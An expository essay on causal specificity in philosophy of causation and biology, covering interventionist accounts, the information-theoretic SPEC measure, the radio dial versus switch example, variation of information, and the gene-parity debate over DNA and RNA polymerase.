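# Causal specificity: fine-grained control, switch-like causes and optimizers

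## What causal specificity is and how it is measured

Causal specificity is the degree to which different settings of a cause produce different outcomes, so that someone who can set the cause has fine control over the effect. The knob of a gas burner is a highly specific cause of the flame, because each position gives a flame of a different height. The match that lights the gas is just as necessary a cause of the flame, but it works like a switch. The idea comes from the philosophy of causation and is used mainly in the philosophy of biology, where authors disagree over whether genes differ in principle from the many other causes of an organism's development. Since 2015 philosophers have also been able to quantify causal specificity using information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication.

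A thermostat or a foraging animal brings about a narrow range of outcomes from many starting points. A measure of fine control might also distinguish such steering systems from causes whose effects are large but coarse, depending on what exactly it measures.

### Telling causes apart

Most philosophical work on causation has been about what makes something a cause at all. Ferreira Ruiz (2021), in *What is Causal Specificity About, and What is it Good for*, describes the complementary project of distinguishing among an effect's known causes. A fire needs oxygen as well as a match, but hardly anyone would say that oxygen caused the fire. John Stuart Mill thought such choices reflect only the interests of the person explaining, and many philosophers still agree.

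The match and the oxygen differ objectively in at least one way, however. Planer and Pain (2024), in *Expanding the causal menu*, a paper on explanations of human evolution, take this difference from the philosopher Kenneth Waters. Just before the fire lit, the match went from unstruck to struck, while the oxygen was there throughout. The match is therefore an actual difference maker and the oxygen only a potential one. Our interests determine which fire and which stretch of time we want to explain, but which causes varied during that time is a matter of fact. This distinction doesn't separate causes that all vary. Suppose a cook turns the knob and strikes a match, and the flame goes from nothing to medium-low to high. The knob and the match are both actual difference makers, but they differ in specificity, because only the knob accounts for the steps in between.

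These comparisons start from a deliberately minimal notion of cause, which comes from the philosopher of science James Woodward's account, interventionism. On this account, X is a cause of Y if, in some background circumstances, intervening on X could change Y or the probabilities of its values. An intervention sets X from outside and can change Y only through X. Pushing down a barometer's needle by hand is an intervention on the needle, and since no storm follows, the needle does not cause storms. The oxygen, the match, the knob and even the dryness of the match all count as causes of the flame. Planer and Pain consider this permissiveness a strength because one can build more demanding notions of cause on it.

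Woodward's *Causation in Biology* (a 2009 preprint, published as a journal article in 2010) discusses three such notions: specificity, stability and proportionality. Stability concerns the range of background conditions under which a cause continues to have its effect. Proportionality, according to Weber's *Coherent Causal Control*, means choosing causal variables that contain all the information relevant to the effect and nothing else. A cause can rate high on one of these and low on another. For example, a light switch that works in any weather is stable but offers no fine control.

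### From influence to fine-grained control

Before Woodward, David Lewis had described something very like specificity, though for a different purpose. Lewis had long held that, roughly, C causes E when E would not have happened without C. This view has trouble with cases where a backup would have produced E anyway. *Causation as Influence* (Lewis 2000) discusses an example in which a sergeant and a major both shout "Advance!" at soldiers who obey the higher rank whenever orders conflict. The soldiers advance because of the major, but if the major had kept silent, they would have advanced on the sergeant's order. The simple test therefore implies that the major's order did not cause the advance.

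Lewis's remedy was to consider many alterations of the cause and not only its absence. If the major had shouted "Retreat!" the soldiers would have retreated, and if he had shouted "Take cover!" they would have taken cover. Similar changes to the sergeant's order, with the major's held fixed, would have made next to no difference. In general, C *influences* E when a substantial range of alterations of C, none too far from what really happened, would have led to versions of E at least some of which differ. Lewis summed this up as dependence of "how, when, and whether upon how, when, and whether". Influence comes in rough degrees. It is greater when the alterations of the cause are more numerous and varied, and when the resulting versions of the effect differ more.

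Lewis meant influence to serve in a definition of causation, but Ferreira Ruiz reports a broad consensus that it fails in that role. One of Lewis's own cases illustrates the problem. A neuroscientist who wants Jones to behave in a certain way reads Jones's brain, and will take control only if the reading predicts some other behaviour. The reading predicts the desired behaviour, so the neuroscientist does nothing. Jones's initial brain state surely caused the behaviour, yet it had no influence on it, since the neuroscientist would have corrected any deviation. Lewis dealt with the case by tracing causation through a chain of steps, each of which influences the next, even if the first has no influence on the last. In any system with a regulator that corrects deviations, the starting state likewise loses its influence on the outcome.

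Woodward used the pattern to grade relations that already count as causal. His condition, INF, concerns the mapping from states of C to states of E that interventions would reveal. In Ferreira Ruiz's formulation, C and E each have a number of possible states, and many states of C each lead reliably to a single state of E. Not too many states of C lead to the same state of E, and most states of E have at least one state of C that leads to them. The ideal is a one-to-one mapping. Real cases usually fall short, and Woodward counts them as more specific the closer they come to it.

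The burner fits the condition well. Planer and Pain give its knob eight positions, from 0 to 315 degrees in steps of 45, and the flame eight corresponding states, from absent to ultra-high. The match has too few states to fit the condition, only two, however reliably it lights the gas.

This fine-grained influence is one of two things Woodward means by specificity. The other is the older ideal of one cause, one effect. Smoking is not specific to lung cancer in this sense, because it also causes heart disease, and lung cancer is not specific to smoking, because asbestos causes it too. This second sense concerns kinds of cause and kinds of effect, regardless of how many settings each has. If a knob that adjusted the flame in eight steps also dimmed the kitchen lights, it would have just as much fine-grained influence on the flame, but it would no longer have only one effect.

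### Putting the idea into bits

INF uses words such as "many" and "most", which are of little help in deciding which of two fairly specific causes is more specific. Griffiths, Pocheville, Calcott and colleagues (2015) therefore proposed a quantitative measure in *Measuring Causal Specificity*. It uses three ideas from information theory and one from the theory of causal models.

*Entropy* is the average uncertainty about a variable. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

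H(X) = −Σ p(x) log2 p(x),

and the unit is the bit. For n equally likely values the formula reduces to log2 n, which gives 1 bit for a fair coin, about 2.58 bits for a fair die and 3 bits for a knob that is equally likely to be in any of eight positions. Unequal probabilities lower the figure. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, since anyone who always guesses heads will mostly be right.

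Suppose now that someone rolls a die out of sight and announces only whether the number is odd or even. Three faces remain possible, so the listener's remaining uncertainty is log2 3, or about 1.58 bits. This remainder, averaged over the possible announcements, is the *conditional entropy* of the die given the announcement. The announcement has removed 2.58 − 1.58 = 1 bit of uncertainty, which is the *mutual information* between the two variables. Mutual information is the same in both directions, and here seeing the face of the die would also remove 1 bit, which is all the uncertainty about whether the number is odd or even.

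Nothing so far involves causes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl represents interventions on them with the *do operator*. The expression do(C = c) means setting C to the value c from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it; some authors write a hat over the C instead. In Pearl's models, every variable has a mechanism, which fixes the probabilities of its values given the values of its direct causes. The probability of any overall state of the system is the product of the probabilities given by these mechanisms. Intervening on C means replacing its mechanism with the constant c and leaving all the others unchanged. The probability of an effect under this intervention, p(e|do(c)), can be quite different from p(e|c), its probability in cases where C happens to equal c.

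To obtain the specificity of C for E, one first chooses how probable each intervention is to be. Over the whole set of interventions the effect then takes the value e with probability

p(e) = Σ p(do(c)) p(e|do(c)),

where the sum runs over the settings c, and H(E) is the entropy of this distribution. For each single setting there is some uncertainty left about E, possibly none. Averaging that remainder over the settings gives H(E|do(C)). The specificity measure, SPEC, is the difference:

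SPEC = I(do(C);E) = H(E) − H(E|do(C)).

It is the number of bits of uncertainty about the effect that are removed by learning how someone has set the cause. With the gas lit and all eight positions equally likely, the burner's knob has a specificity of 3 − 0 = 3 bits. With the knob fixed at medium, striking or not striking the match determines which of two states the flame is in. If both are equally likely, the match has a specificity of 1 bit, the maximum for a two-state cause.

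Griffiths and colleagues show that the specificity of a cause is not well defined without a probability distribution over its states. If a cook leaves the knob at "off" on nine occasions out of ten and spreads the rest evenly over the other seven positions, the knob's score falls from 3 bits to 0.75, below that of a match with even odds. SPEC also depends on how other causes behave. If all eight positions are equally likely but someone strikes a match on only half of the occasions, turning the knob often has no effect, and its score is about 1.34 bits.

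### Four small mappings

Griffiths and colleagues illustrate the measure with mappings small enough to check by hand. In each mapping, all settings of the cause are equally likely.

In the one-to-one mapping, each of two settings of the cause has its own effect. Learning the setting removes the 1 bit of uncertainty about the effect, so SPEC is 1 bit. In the scrambled mapping, either of two settings can lead to either of two effects with equal probability. Learning the setting leaves the full bit of uncertainty, so SPEC is 0. In the branching mapping, one setting gives the first or second of four effects at random, and the other gives the third or fourth. Learning the setting reduces the uncertainty from 2 bits to 1, so SPEC is 1 bit. In the merging mapping, four settings lead to two effects, two settings to each. Learning the setting removes the full bit of uncertainty, so SPEC is again 1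 bit.

| Mapping | H(E) | Left after setting the cause, H(E\|do(C)) | SPEC | Left about the setting after seeing the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one (2 settings, 2 effects) | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Scrambled (2 settings, 2 effects) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Branching (2 settings, 4 effects) | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Merging (4 settings, 2 effects) | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

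Three of the four mappings score the same, which Ferreira Ruiz takes as a sign of a problem with the concept itself. Ferreira Ruiz argues that accounts of specificity conflate two independent properties. *Repertoire* is the number of possibilities for the cause and for the effect. *Connectedness* is how the two sets of possibilities map onto each other, with a one-to-one mapping as the ideal. An ordinary switch has a tiny repertoire but perfect connectedness, so it is unclear whether it is the least or the most specific kind of cause. Writers who treat a switch as the opposite of a dial tacitly assume that repertoire matters more.

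Ferreira Ruiz also objects that the entropy of the cause plays no role in SPEC, and that the measure therefore misrepresents repertoire. This reading of the formula seems to me only half right.

SPEC cannot exceed the entropy of the interventions, so its maximum is 1 bit for a cause with two settings and 3 bits for a cause with eight. Splitting one setting into two that do the same thing, as in the merging mapping, does not change SPEC, and neither does adding effects that the cause cannot be used to choose between, as in the branching mapping. The table's remaining columns record this extra variety in settings and effects. In 2019 the philosopher Pierrick Bourrat proposed a companion measure, the variation of information, which adds the uncertainty about the effect that remains once the setting is known to the uncertainty about the setting that remains once the effect is known. It captures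 one-to-one specificity, or how close a mapping is to one-to-one regardless of the number of states. It is 0 for any one-to-one mapping, 1 bit each for the branching and merging mappings, and 2 bits for the scrambled mapping. A good switch therefore gets a perfect score, whereas SPEC is higher for one-to-one mappings with more states.

### Setting a cause and merely watching it

Mutual information is symmetrical, but the specificity of C for E is not the same as the specificity of E for C. When someone sets the knob, the flame gives as much information about the knob's position as the position gives about the flame. But measuring the flame's specificity for the knob requires a different experiment, in which one sets the flame and watches the knob. Smothering the flame with a lid does not turn the knob, so the flame has no specificity for the knob, even though the knob has 3 bits of specificity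 for the flame. In *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control*, Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2023) prove that a close relative of SPEC is always zero in at least one of the two directions if the causal model has no loops.

Their running example also shows why observed correlation can't replace intervention. An ice-cream shop has low, medium or high sales. Warm weather, which occurs on half of all days, raises sales by one step, and so does advertising, which occurs on a quarter of days. The number of people wearing shorts closely follows the weather but has no effect on sales. The entropy of sales is about 1.41 bits. Observing the number of people in shorts reduces it by 0.56 bits, while observing advertising reduces it by only 0.41, so an owner who relied on observed mutual information would try to get more people to wear shorts. Intervening on the number of people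 in shorts gives 0 bits of information about sales. Intervening on advertising still gives 0.41 bits, because the weather then leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about sales.

A cause can also be uncorrelated with its effect. *Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006) describes a network in which two variables, X and Y, both copy a fair coin, W. A fourth variable, Z, is 1 if X and Y differ and 0 if they agree. X and Y share 1 bit of mutual information although neither affects the other. Z is always 0 because the coin's effects through X and Y cancel out, so it correlates with nothing. But if an intervention holds Y fixed, Z varies with the coin, and the causal contribution of W to Z is 1 bit.

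Lizier and Prokopenko (2010), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, found a similar gap in a cellular automaton, a row of on/off cells that all update at once, each by the same rule from its own state and those of its two neighbours. They measured how much a neighbour's state improves a prediction of the cell based on the cell's own history, and how much changing the neighbour would change the cell. For one much-studied rule, the predictive measure averaged 0.08 bits and the causal measure 0.52. The two measures differed most clearly where the cells were running through a regular cycle. There a cell's past predicts its future almost perfectly, so observing the neighbour adds almost nothing to the prediction, but changing the neighbour would disturb the cycle.

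Observations can be enough, without carrying out the interventions, if the causal structure is known and the common causes have been recorded. The ice-cream seller could compare only days with the same weather, average the results over warm and cold days, and find that shorts make no difference. But the assumption about which variables to hold constant cannot come from observation alone.

### Close relatives of the measure

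Researchers in other fields had arrived at much the same quantity. Kevin Korb and colleagues, who work on causal networks in computer science, published an information-theoretic measure of "causal power" in 2011. Ay and Polani's *information flow*, published in 2008, came out of the study of complex systems, where the aim was to follow information through a network. Information flow equals SPEC when no other variable is held fixed and the settings of the cause are weighted by how often they naturally occur. The same family includes effective information, which weights all settings equally, and empowerment, which uses the weights that maximize the result.

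Simoes and colleagues developed *causal information gain* to generalise the measure of Griffiths and colleagues. They want to rank variables by how much control each gives over an outcome, so that users of machine learning can tell features worth acting on from features that merely predict. Their definition takes the initial entropy of the effect from the undisturbed system rather than from the set of interventions, which can change the result. For the ice-cream shop's advertising, causal information gain is 0.41 bits whatever the probabilities of the interventions, while SPEC is 0.5 bits when the interventions are equally probable. The two measures differ more in Ay and Polani's coin network. Z never varies when the system is left alone, but setting X from outside breaks the agreement between X and Y and makes Z random. SPEC for X is then 0 bits, and causal information gain is −1 bit because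 the intervention has added uncertainty about Z.

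## A radio's tuning dial and its on/off switch

A radio's tuning dial and its on/off switch both affect what a listener hears, but only the dial gives fine control over the choice of station. Woodward used this contrast to explain fine-grained influence. Philosophers of biology have since used it as a model of DNA and RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA and supposedly works like a switch. Measured with SPEC, the dial is more specific than the switch on some assumptions and less specific on others, although it seems obviously the more specific cause. A second measure can rank the two controls in the opposite order from SPEC.

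### Scoring the two controls

In *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, Calcott (2017) turned the example into a small model. The switch has two positions and the dial has eight, each tuned to a different station. The listener hears either one of the eight stations or silence, so the effect has nine possible values.

Suppose someone sets both controls at random, with every position equally likely. There are sixteen combinations, each with a probability of 1/16. In eight of them the radio is off, so silence has a probability of 1/2, while each station has a probability of 1/16. The entropy of what the listener hears is

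1/2 × 1 + 8 × 1/16 × 4 = 2.5 bits.

Once we know the dial's position, the radio is equally likely to be playing that station or silent. This leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so the dial's specificity is 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 bits. Learning that the switch is off leaves no uncertainty, but learning that it is on leaves eight equally likely stations, or 3 bits. The average is 1.5 bits, so the switch's specificity is 2.5 − 1.5 = 1 bit. The dial is more specific than the switch, as intuition suggests, but only by half a bit.

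The lead is small because the dial does nothing half of the time. A listener who hears a station can tell which of eight positions the dial is in, which is worth 3 bits, but silence reveals nothing about the dial's position. The dial's score of 1.5 bits is the average of 3 and 0. The switch scores the same whether the listener hears sound or silence, since both reveal its position. Calcott describes the problem as how to compare a cause that is fine-grained some of the time with one that is never fine-grained but always makes a difference.

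The same reasoning works for any number of stations, n, and any probability, p, that the radio is on. The listener's uncertainty has two parts. The first is whether there is any sound at all, and its size is the entropy of p:

H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2 (1 − p).

The second is which station is playing. It amounts to log2 n bits, but it arises only when the radio is on, so on average it contributes p log2 n. Learning the position of the switch removes the first part, and learning the position of the dial removes the second. Hence

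specificity of the dial = p log2 n

specificity of the switch = H(p).

When the switch is equally likely to be on or off, doubling the number of stations adds half a bit to the dial's score. Calcott gets 2 bits for sixteen stations and 2.5 for thirty-two, while the switch stays at 1 bit, the maximum for two positions. With four stations, the dial and the switch tie at 1 bit. With three, the dial scores only 0.79 bits, so the switch is the more specific cause. The intuition that the dial is more specific therefore depends on an unstated assumption about the number of stations.

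The two scores add up to the full 2.5 bits because the switch determines whether the radio plays and the dial determines which station it plays. The scores of two causes don't always add up to the total. For example, a staircase lamp may have one switch upstairs and another downstairs, wired so that flipping either always changes whether the lamp is on. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, learning the position of one leaves the lamp just as likely to be on as off. Each switch then has a specificity of 0 bits, although together they completely determine whether the lamp is on. If the downstairs switch stays in one position, the upstairs switch has a specificity of 1 bit.

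For the radio, too, one can hold one control still while varying the other. Calcott calls the comparison of 1.5 bits with 1 bit *competitive*, because it ranks the two causes by their scores, and proposes a *hierarchical* analysis instead. This treats the switch as a background cause that controls the relation between the dial and the sound. The dial has a specificity of 3 bits when the radio is on and none when it is off. One then measures the switch's specificity for this relation instead of for the sound. In one position of the switch, every dial setting gives a different station, and in the other, every setting gives silence. If the two positions are equally likely, the switch has 1 bit of specificity for the relation. For someone who is already listening, 3 bits is the relevant figure for the dial, and the competitive score understates the control the dial gives.

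### How often the radio is on

Calcott's figures assume that the radio is on half of the time. If the four-station radio is on nine-tenths of the time instead, the dial's specificity rises from 1 bit to 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 bits and the switch's falls from 1 bit to 0.47, even though the wiring is the same. The dial has an effect more often, and the switch removes less uncertainty because the radio is usually on.

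| Time the radio is on | Dial, 4 stations | Dial, 8 stations | Switch | Fewest stations that put the dial ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours a day | 0.17 bits | 0.25 bits | 0.41 bits | 32 |
| Half of the time | 1.0 bits | 1.5 bits | 1.0 bits | 5 |
| Nine-tenths of the time | 1.8 bits | 2.7 bits | 0.47 bits | 2 |
| Always | 2 bits | 3 bits | 0 bits | 2 |

The eight-station dial is more specific than the switch only if the radio is on for more than about 29% of the time, or just under seven hours a day. If the dial's positions are not equally probable, their entropy replaces log2 n in the formula. That entropy is 0.75 bits for a listener who keeps an eight-station dial on one favourite nine times out of ten, as the cook kept the gas knob at "off". If the radio is equally likely to be on or off, the dial then scores 0.37 bits, well below the switch.

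*Measuring Causal Specificity* established that a cause's specificity is undefined without probabilities for its settings. As the radio example shows, these probabilities, together with those of the other causes, can also determine which of two causes is more specific. The claim that dials are more specific than switches is therefore incomplete without the probabilities, even when everyone agrees on how the radio works.

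The right probabilities depend on the question. Calcott's equal probabilities are those of an ideal experiment, which suits the question of what someone could do with each control. Explaining the sounds that a particular radio actually makes requires probabilities that reflect how it is used. Suppose a household has its radio on for two hours a day and is as loyal to one station as the listener above. The uncertainty about what the radio is playing at a random moment is then 0.48 bits. The switch accounts for 0.41 bits of this and the dial for only 0.06, although the dial still offers far more choice to anyone who starts turning it.

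Lüchinger (2022), in *Searching Probabilistic Difference-Making within Specificity*, uses the convention that suits the household's question, in which interventions leave the probabilities of the settings unchanged. Under this convention, the pattern of use can even outweigh reliability. Two of Lüchinger's numerical examples can stand for a pair of faulty lamp switches. The first switch spends 40% of the time in one position, where it works 90% of the time, and 60% in the other, where it works 80% of the time. The second works 90% of the time in both positions but spends 80% of the time in one of them. The first switch is less reliable but has the higher specificity, 0.38 bits against 0.36, because its use is more even.

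Lüchinger compared SPEC with a measure of probabilistic difference-making, which reflects how strongly the probability of each setting differs between occasions with a given effect and occasions without it. The more reliable switch scores higher on this measure, at 0.56 to 0.50. Across 729 combinations of probabilities, the two measures tended to rise and fall together, but with many exceptions. A cause can therefore become more specific while making less of a probabilistic difference.

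### Repertoire and connectedness

Ferreira Ruiz thinks that agreeing on the probabilities would not solve the problem, because the concept itself mixes repertoire (how many possibilities there are) with connectedness (how they map onto each other). Three car radios illustrate the difference. The first has a dial with twenty positions for twenty different stations. The second has four positions for the four stations that reach a small village. These two are equally well connected and differ only in repertoire. The third also has twenty positions, but twelve play the same programme of Genesis songs, three play the same country music, and the other five play five different programmes. It differs from the first in connectedness.

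If the radios are on and all dial positions are equally likely, SPEC is 4.32 bits for the first radio, 2 bits for the second and 1.93 bits for the third. A large dial with many redundant positions thus scores almost the same as a small dial with none, so SPEC alone is not enough to tell them apart.

A switch is harder to classify because it has a small repertoire but perfect connectedness. The radio example uses the switch as the model of an unspecific cause, whereas Lüchinger calls a light switch "maximally specific" for its bulb because it gives complete control over the bulb's two states. The measure treats a switch as a dial with two positions. Ferreira Ruiz asks in what sense a switch would then be an extreme case of a dial, since it ranks lowest in repertoire and highest in connectedness.

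The radio also provides a test of Ferreira Ruiz's charge that SPEC ignores the range of the cause, since H(E) − H(E|do(C)) has no term for the cause's own entropy. The charge overlooks the symmetry of mutual information, by which the same quantity is also

SPEC = H(do(C)) − H(do(C)|E).

Here H(do(C)) is the entropy of the settings that someone might choose, and H(do(C)|E) is the uncertainty about the chosen setting that remains after observing the effect. For Calcott's dial, the settings have an entropy of 3 bits. Hearing a station removes all of the uncertainty about the dial and hearing silence removes none, so on average 1.5 bits remain. The result is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 bits, as before. If the dial has sixteen positions and sixteen stations, the first term rises to 4 bits, the second to 2, and SPEC to 2. The first version of the formula also depends on the range of the cause, because H(E) is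 the entropy of the effect over the whole set of interventions and so varies with the settings included in that set.

Part of the complaint still holds. SPEC leaves out values that the cause might have in nature but that nobody includes among the interventions. Redundant settings don't raise SPEC either, because each one adds as much to the second term as to the first. The car radios show how the subtraction works.

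| Car radio | Entropy of the settings, H(do(C)) | Left after hearing the programme, H(do(C)\|E) | SPEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 positions, 20 programmes | 4.32 bits | 0 bits | 4.32 bits |
| 4 positions, 4 programmes | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| 20 positions, 7 programmes | 4.32 bits | 2.39 bits | 1.93 bits |

The rewritten formula refutes the objection about range but supports the larger one. Its first term reflects the variety of states the cause can take, and its second reflects a failure of connection between cause and effect. Subtracting the second from the first can give nearly the same result for very different pairs of values. A dial with about 2 bits of specificity could have four useful positions or twenty mostly redundant ones.

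Ferreira Ruiz considers two responses. One is to split specificity into two coherent properties, with repertoire belonging to the variables and connectedness to the mapping between them. But then one cause may rank higher on repertoire and another on connectedness, and neither property alone captures what people had in mind when they contrasted DNA with the polymerase. The other is to keep the combined notion and give up on ranking every pair of causes. One could still rank causes that differ in one component and match in the other, such as the first and second car radios, but there would be no general rule for weighing one component against the other.

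### Measuring how close a cause is to one-to-one

Bourrat, in *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity*, chose to split the notion and to measure each part. On this account SPEC measures the range of a cause's influence, which is Bourrat's name for fine-grained influence. The variation of information, the sum of the two remaining uncertainties, measures how far the mapping is from one-to-one:

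VI = H(E|do(C)) + H(do(C)|E).

Since a one-to-one mapping scores 0, VI is a measure of *un*specificity, and low values are good.

Bourrat uses a bacterial example to argue that the difference matters in practice. In one strain, a gene has four variants, two of which make the cell resistant to an antibiotic. In another strain, the same gene has only two variants, one of which confers resistance. If the variants in each strain are equally probable, the gene has 1 bit of specificity for resistance in both strains. But replacing a cell's variant with a different one at random changes its resistance only two-thirds of the time in the first strain, and every time in the second. VI also differs between the strains, at 1 bit in the first and 0 in the second.

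Treating variants with the same effect as a single setting would remove the difference. Bourrat objects that biologists compare many strains and need the same kind of intervention in each. Changing a gene into one particular sequence is a different physical procedure from changing it into either of two sequences at random.

VI has its own drawback, because it grows with the entropy of the variables. A dial with four positions and two stations, with two positions for each station, has a VI of 1 bit. Two such dials, working two separate radios, have sixteen combinations of positions, four combinations of stations and a VI of 2 bits, although neither dial is any less one-to-one. Bourrat therefore divides VI by the *joint entropy*, H(do(C),E), which is the uncertainty about the setting and the effect taken together. This *normalized* variation of information always lies between 0 and 1. It is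 1/2 for the single dial and 2/4, also 1/2, for the pair.

Calcott replied in *Further Clarification on Permissive and Instructive Causes* (2019), as part of a dispute over what embryologists mean by a "permissive" cause. The reply points out that subtracting the normalized form from 1 gives a simpler measure, which rises as a cause becomes more specific. The joint entropy consists of the information that the setting and the effect share, which is SPEC, plus the two remainders that make up VI. Taking away the remainders leaves SPEC, so

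1 − VI / H(do(C),E) = SPEC / H(do(C),E).

One-to-one specificity is then the share of the total uncertainty about cause and effect that the two have in common. In his reply, *Being Precise about Precision and One-to-One Specificity*, Bourrat grants that this version is more elegant but denies that it clarifies anything, since the original equations already linked the two measures. He is right about the algebra, but the ratio makes it easier to see that a cause can have high SPEC and low one-to-one specificity if the total uncertainty, which is the denominator, is large enough.

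Calcott's eight-station radio is such a case. For the dial, the joint entropy is 4 bits, made up of 3 bits for the dial's position and 1 bit for whether the radio is on. For the switch, it is 2.5 bits, made up of 1 bit for the switch's position and an average of 1.5 bits for the station.

| Control | SPEC | Left about the sound, H(E\|do(C)) | Left about the setting, H(do(C)\|E) | VI | Joint entropy | SPEC / joint entropy |
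|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial | 1.5 bits | 1 bit | 1.5 bits | 2.5 bits | 4 bits | 0.375 |
| Switch | 1 bit | 1.5 bits | 0 bits | 1.5 bits | 2.5 bits | 0.40 |

The dial has more specificity by SPEC, but the switch is slightly closer to one-to-one. The dial departs from one-to-one in both directions, because each position can lead to a station or to silence, and silence can come from any position. The switch departs from it in only one direction. "On" can lead to any of eight stations, but the listener can always tell from the sound or silence whether the radio is on.

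This reversal holds only when the radio has five to nine stations, where the dial scores higher than the switch on SPEC but lower on the ratio. With ten or more stations, the dial scores higher on both. At even odds and with n stations, the dial's ratio is log2 n / (2 log2 n + 2) and the switch's is 2 / (2 + log2 n), and they are equal when log2 n = 1 + √5, or n ≈ 9.4. With sixteen stations, for example, the ratios are 0.40 for the dial and 0.33 for the switch. Bourrat found the same pattern in a model of DNA copying with the same structure, where DNA sequences take the place of dial positions. At even odds, the two causes in that model are equally one-to-one when there are about 9.4 sequences.

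The ratio depends on the probabilities, as SPEC does. With eight stations, the two measures disagree only if the radio is on between about 29% and 52% of the time. Below that range the switch scores higher on both measures, and above it the dial does. If the radio is on 90% of the time, the dial's ratio is 0.78 and the switch's is 0.15.

The dial is a well-connected cause. With the radio on, each of its positions has its own station, and it scores 3 bits with a ratio of 1. With the dial left on one station, the switch scores 1 bit, also with a ratio of 1. The figures of 0.375 and 0.40 are lower because each control interferes with the other, so they mostly reflect how the two work together. The figures from holding one control still fit Ferreira Ruiz's description far better, since the controls differ in repertoire but are equally well connected.

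### One number or several

Bourrat calls a cause "highly specific" only if it does well on both measures. Calcott objects that some important causes, such as DNA, do well on only one. DNA has an enormous number of possible sequences, with a wide range of products, but many changes to a sequence make no difference to the product. Calcott considers both features important, because the wide range generates variation and complex evolutionary change depends on the changes that make no difference. A single combined rating would put DNA in the same intermediate class as causes that are mediocre on both measures. Bourrat agrees that the measures should not be merged into a third one, and replies that the proposal was only to report specificity in two dimensions.

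Even two numbers may not be enough if one of them is VI or the ratio, because both add together two remainders that have different practical meanings. H(E|do(C)), the uncertainty about the effect that remains after setting the cause, matters to someone who wants to bring about a particular effect. Calcott says that a cause has *precision* when this remainder is zero. H(do(C)|E) matters to someone, such as a repairer, who wants to work out the setting from the effect. The switch in the table is perfect for the second purpose and poor for the first. A full profile therefore lists SPEC and both remainders, from which one can calculate every other quantity in the table.

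SPEC alone is often enough to compare how much control two causes give over the same effect. If they are measured over the same set of interventions, they share the same H(E), so the one with the higher SPEC always leaves less uncertainty about the effect. The other figures matter when the causes have different effects, or when redundant settings are important in themselves. A profile of any length needs to include the probabilities of the settings and the states of the other causes, because the dial's SPEC can be 0.25, 1.5 or 3 bits depending on how often the radio is on.

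Even in the full profile, the stations are only labels, and no entry measures how large a change is. Moving between two nearly identical news programmes therefore counts as much as moving from news to opera.

The two remainders do, however, distinguish some causes that SPEC alone cannot. Calcott designed precision for robust switches, in which many different starting conditions lead reliably to a few end states. For example, a tray might have two hollows and sixteen points where someone can release a marble, with eight points leading to each hollow. If all the points are equally likely, the starting point has 1 bit of specificity for where the marble comes to rest, the same as a light switch has for its bulb. In both cases, knowing the cause leaves no uncertainty about the effect. But someone who sees the bulb knows the position of the switch, whereas someone who sees the marble at rest still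 has 3 bits of uncertainty about where it started, which is the amount of variety in the starting points that makes no difference to where it ends up.

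## DNA, RNA polymerase and splicing in the making of RNA

In the biological version of the radio example, a gene's DNA sequence corresponds to the dial and RNA polymerase to the switch. Philosophers made the comparison to explain why biologists treat genes differently from the many other things a cell needs to make RNA and protein. The measure of specificity supports the comparison if one counts every sequence that a gene could have. If one counts only the sequences found among the cells of a single animal, the measured specificity of DNA can be zero, while that of splicing, another cause, is 15 bits.

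### From gene to protein

DNA is a long chain of four kinds of base, called A, C, G and T, and a gene is a stretch of that chain. In *transcription*, RNA polymerase moves along a gene and builds a matching chain of RNA. If the gene codes for a protein, structures called ribosomes then read the resulting messenger RNA (mRNA) three bases at a time. Each triplet, or codon, stands for an amino acid or for the end of the protein. Small molecules called transfer RNAs (tRNAs) deliver the amino acids, and the ribosome links them into a chain. Each tRNA binds to particular codons and carries the matching amino acid, which an enzyme has attached to it. The tRNAs and these enzymes together determine which codon stands for which amino acid.

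In animals, plants and fungi, the RNA copy (the primary transcript) contains coding stretches, or exons, separated by non-coding ones, or introns. In an extra step, *splicing*, a large molecular complex called the spliceosome cuts out the introns and joins the exons. For many genes, it can keep some exons and drop others, depending on which proteins are present in the cell. This is called alternative splicing, and it allows one gene to give rise to several mRNAs and proteins.

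*Causal Selection vs Causal Parity in Biology* (Weber 2017) classifies the steps of gene expression by how their inputs map onto their outputs. Transcription is one-to-one, since changing a base in the gene changes the corresponding base in the transcript. The step from mRNA to protein is merging, because 61 codons stand for only 20 amino acids. The step from primary transcript to mRNA can branch, because the same transcript can be spliced into different mRNAs. Someone who knows the gene may therefore still be uncertain about the mRNA until they learn the state of the splicing machinery.

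### The causal parity thesis

The *causal parity thesis* is the claim that genes do not differ in principle from the other causes of development. It comes from Developmental Systems Theory, a critique of gene-centred biology by Susan Oyama, Paul Griffiths, Russell Gray and others. An organism inherits cell structures, chemical marks on its DNA and gradients of molecules as well as genes, and it needs all of them to develop. Many of these also replicate when a cell divides. Supporters of the theory therefore reject the usual picture in which DNA holds information or a program that the rest of the cell merely carries out.

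Everyone in this debate agrees that genes are necessary but not sufficient. They disagree about whether biologists have any good reason to emphasize genes over the rest of the cell. Waters (2007), in *Causes that Make a Difference*, connects this dispute with Mill's puzzle about choosing among necessary causes.

Some defenders of gene-centred biology accept parity and say only that studying genes has been fruitful for research. Others look for a sense of "information" that applies only to DNA and RNA among the cell's components, which has proved difficult. Specificity offered a way around this because it is a property of the relation between a cause and its effect, so it needs no theory of what molecules mean. DNA also seems highly specific. But a numerical measure could also weaken the case for genes, and Griffiths, a leading critic of gene-centred biology, is the first author of *Measuring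 Causal Specificity*.

### Crick's hypotheses as claims about difference makers

In 1957 Francis Crick, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, proposed two hypotheses about how cells make proteins. According to the *sequence hypothesis*, the order of bases in a nucleic acid (DNA or RNA) is a code for the order of amino acids in a protein. According to the *central dogma*, information that has passed into protein cannot get out again, either to another protein or back to a nucleic acid. Crick used "information" to mean "the precise determination of sequence".

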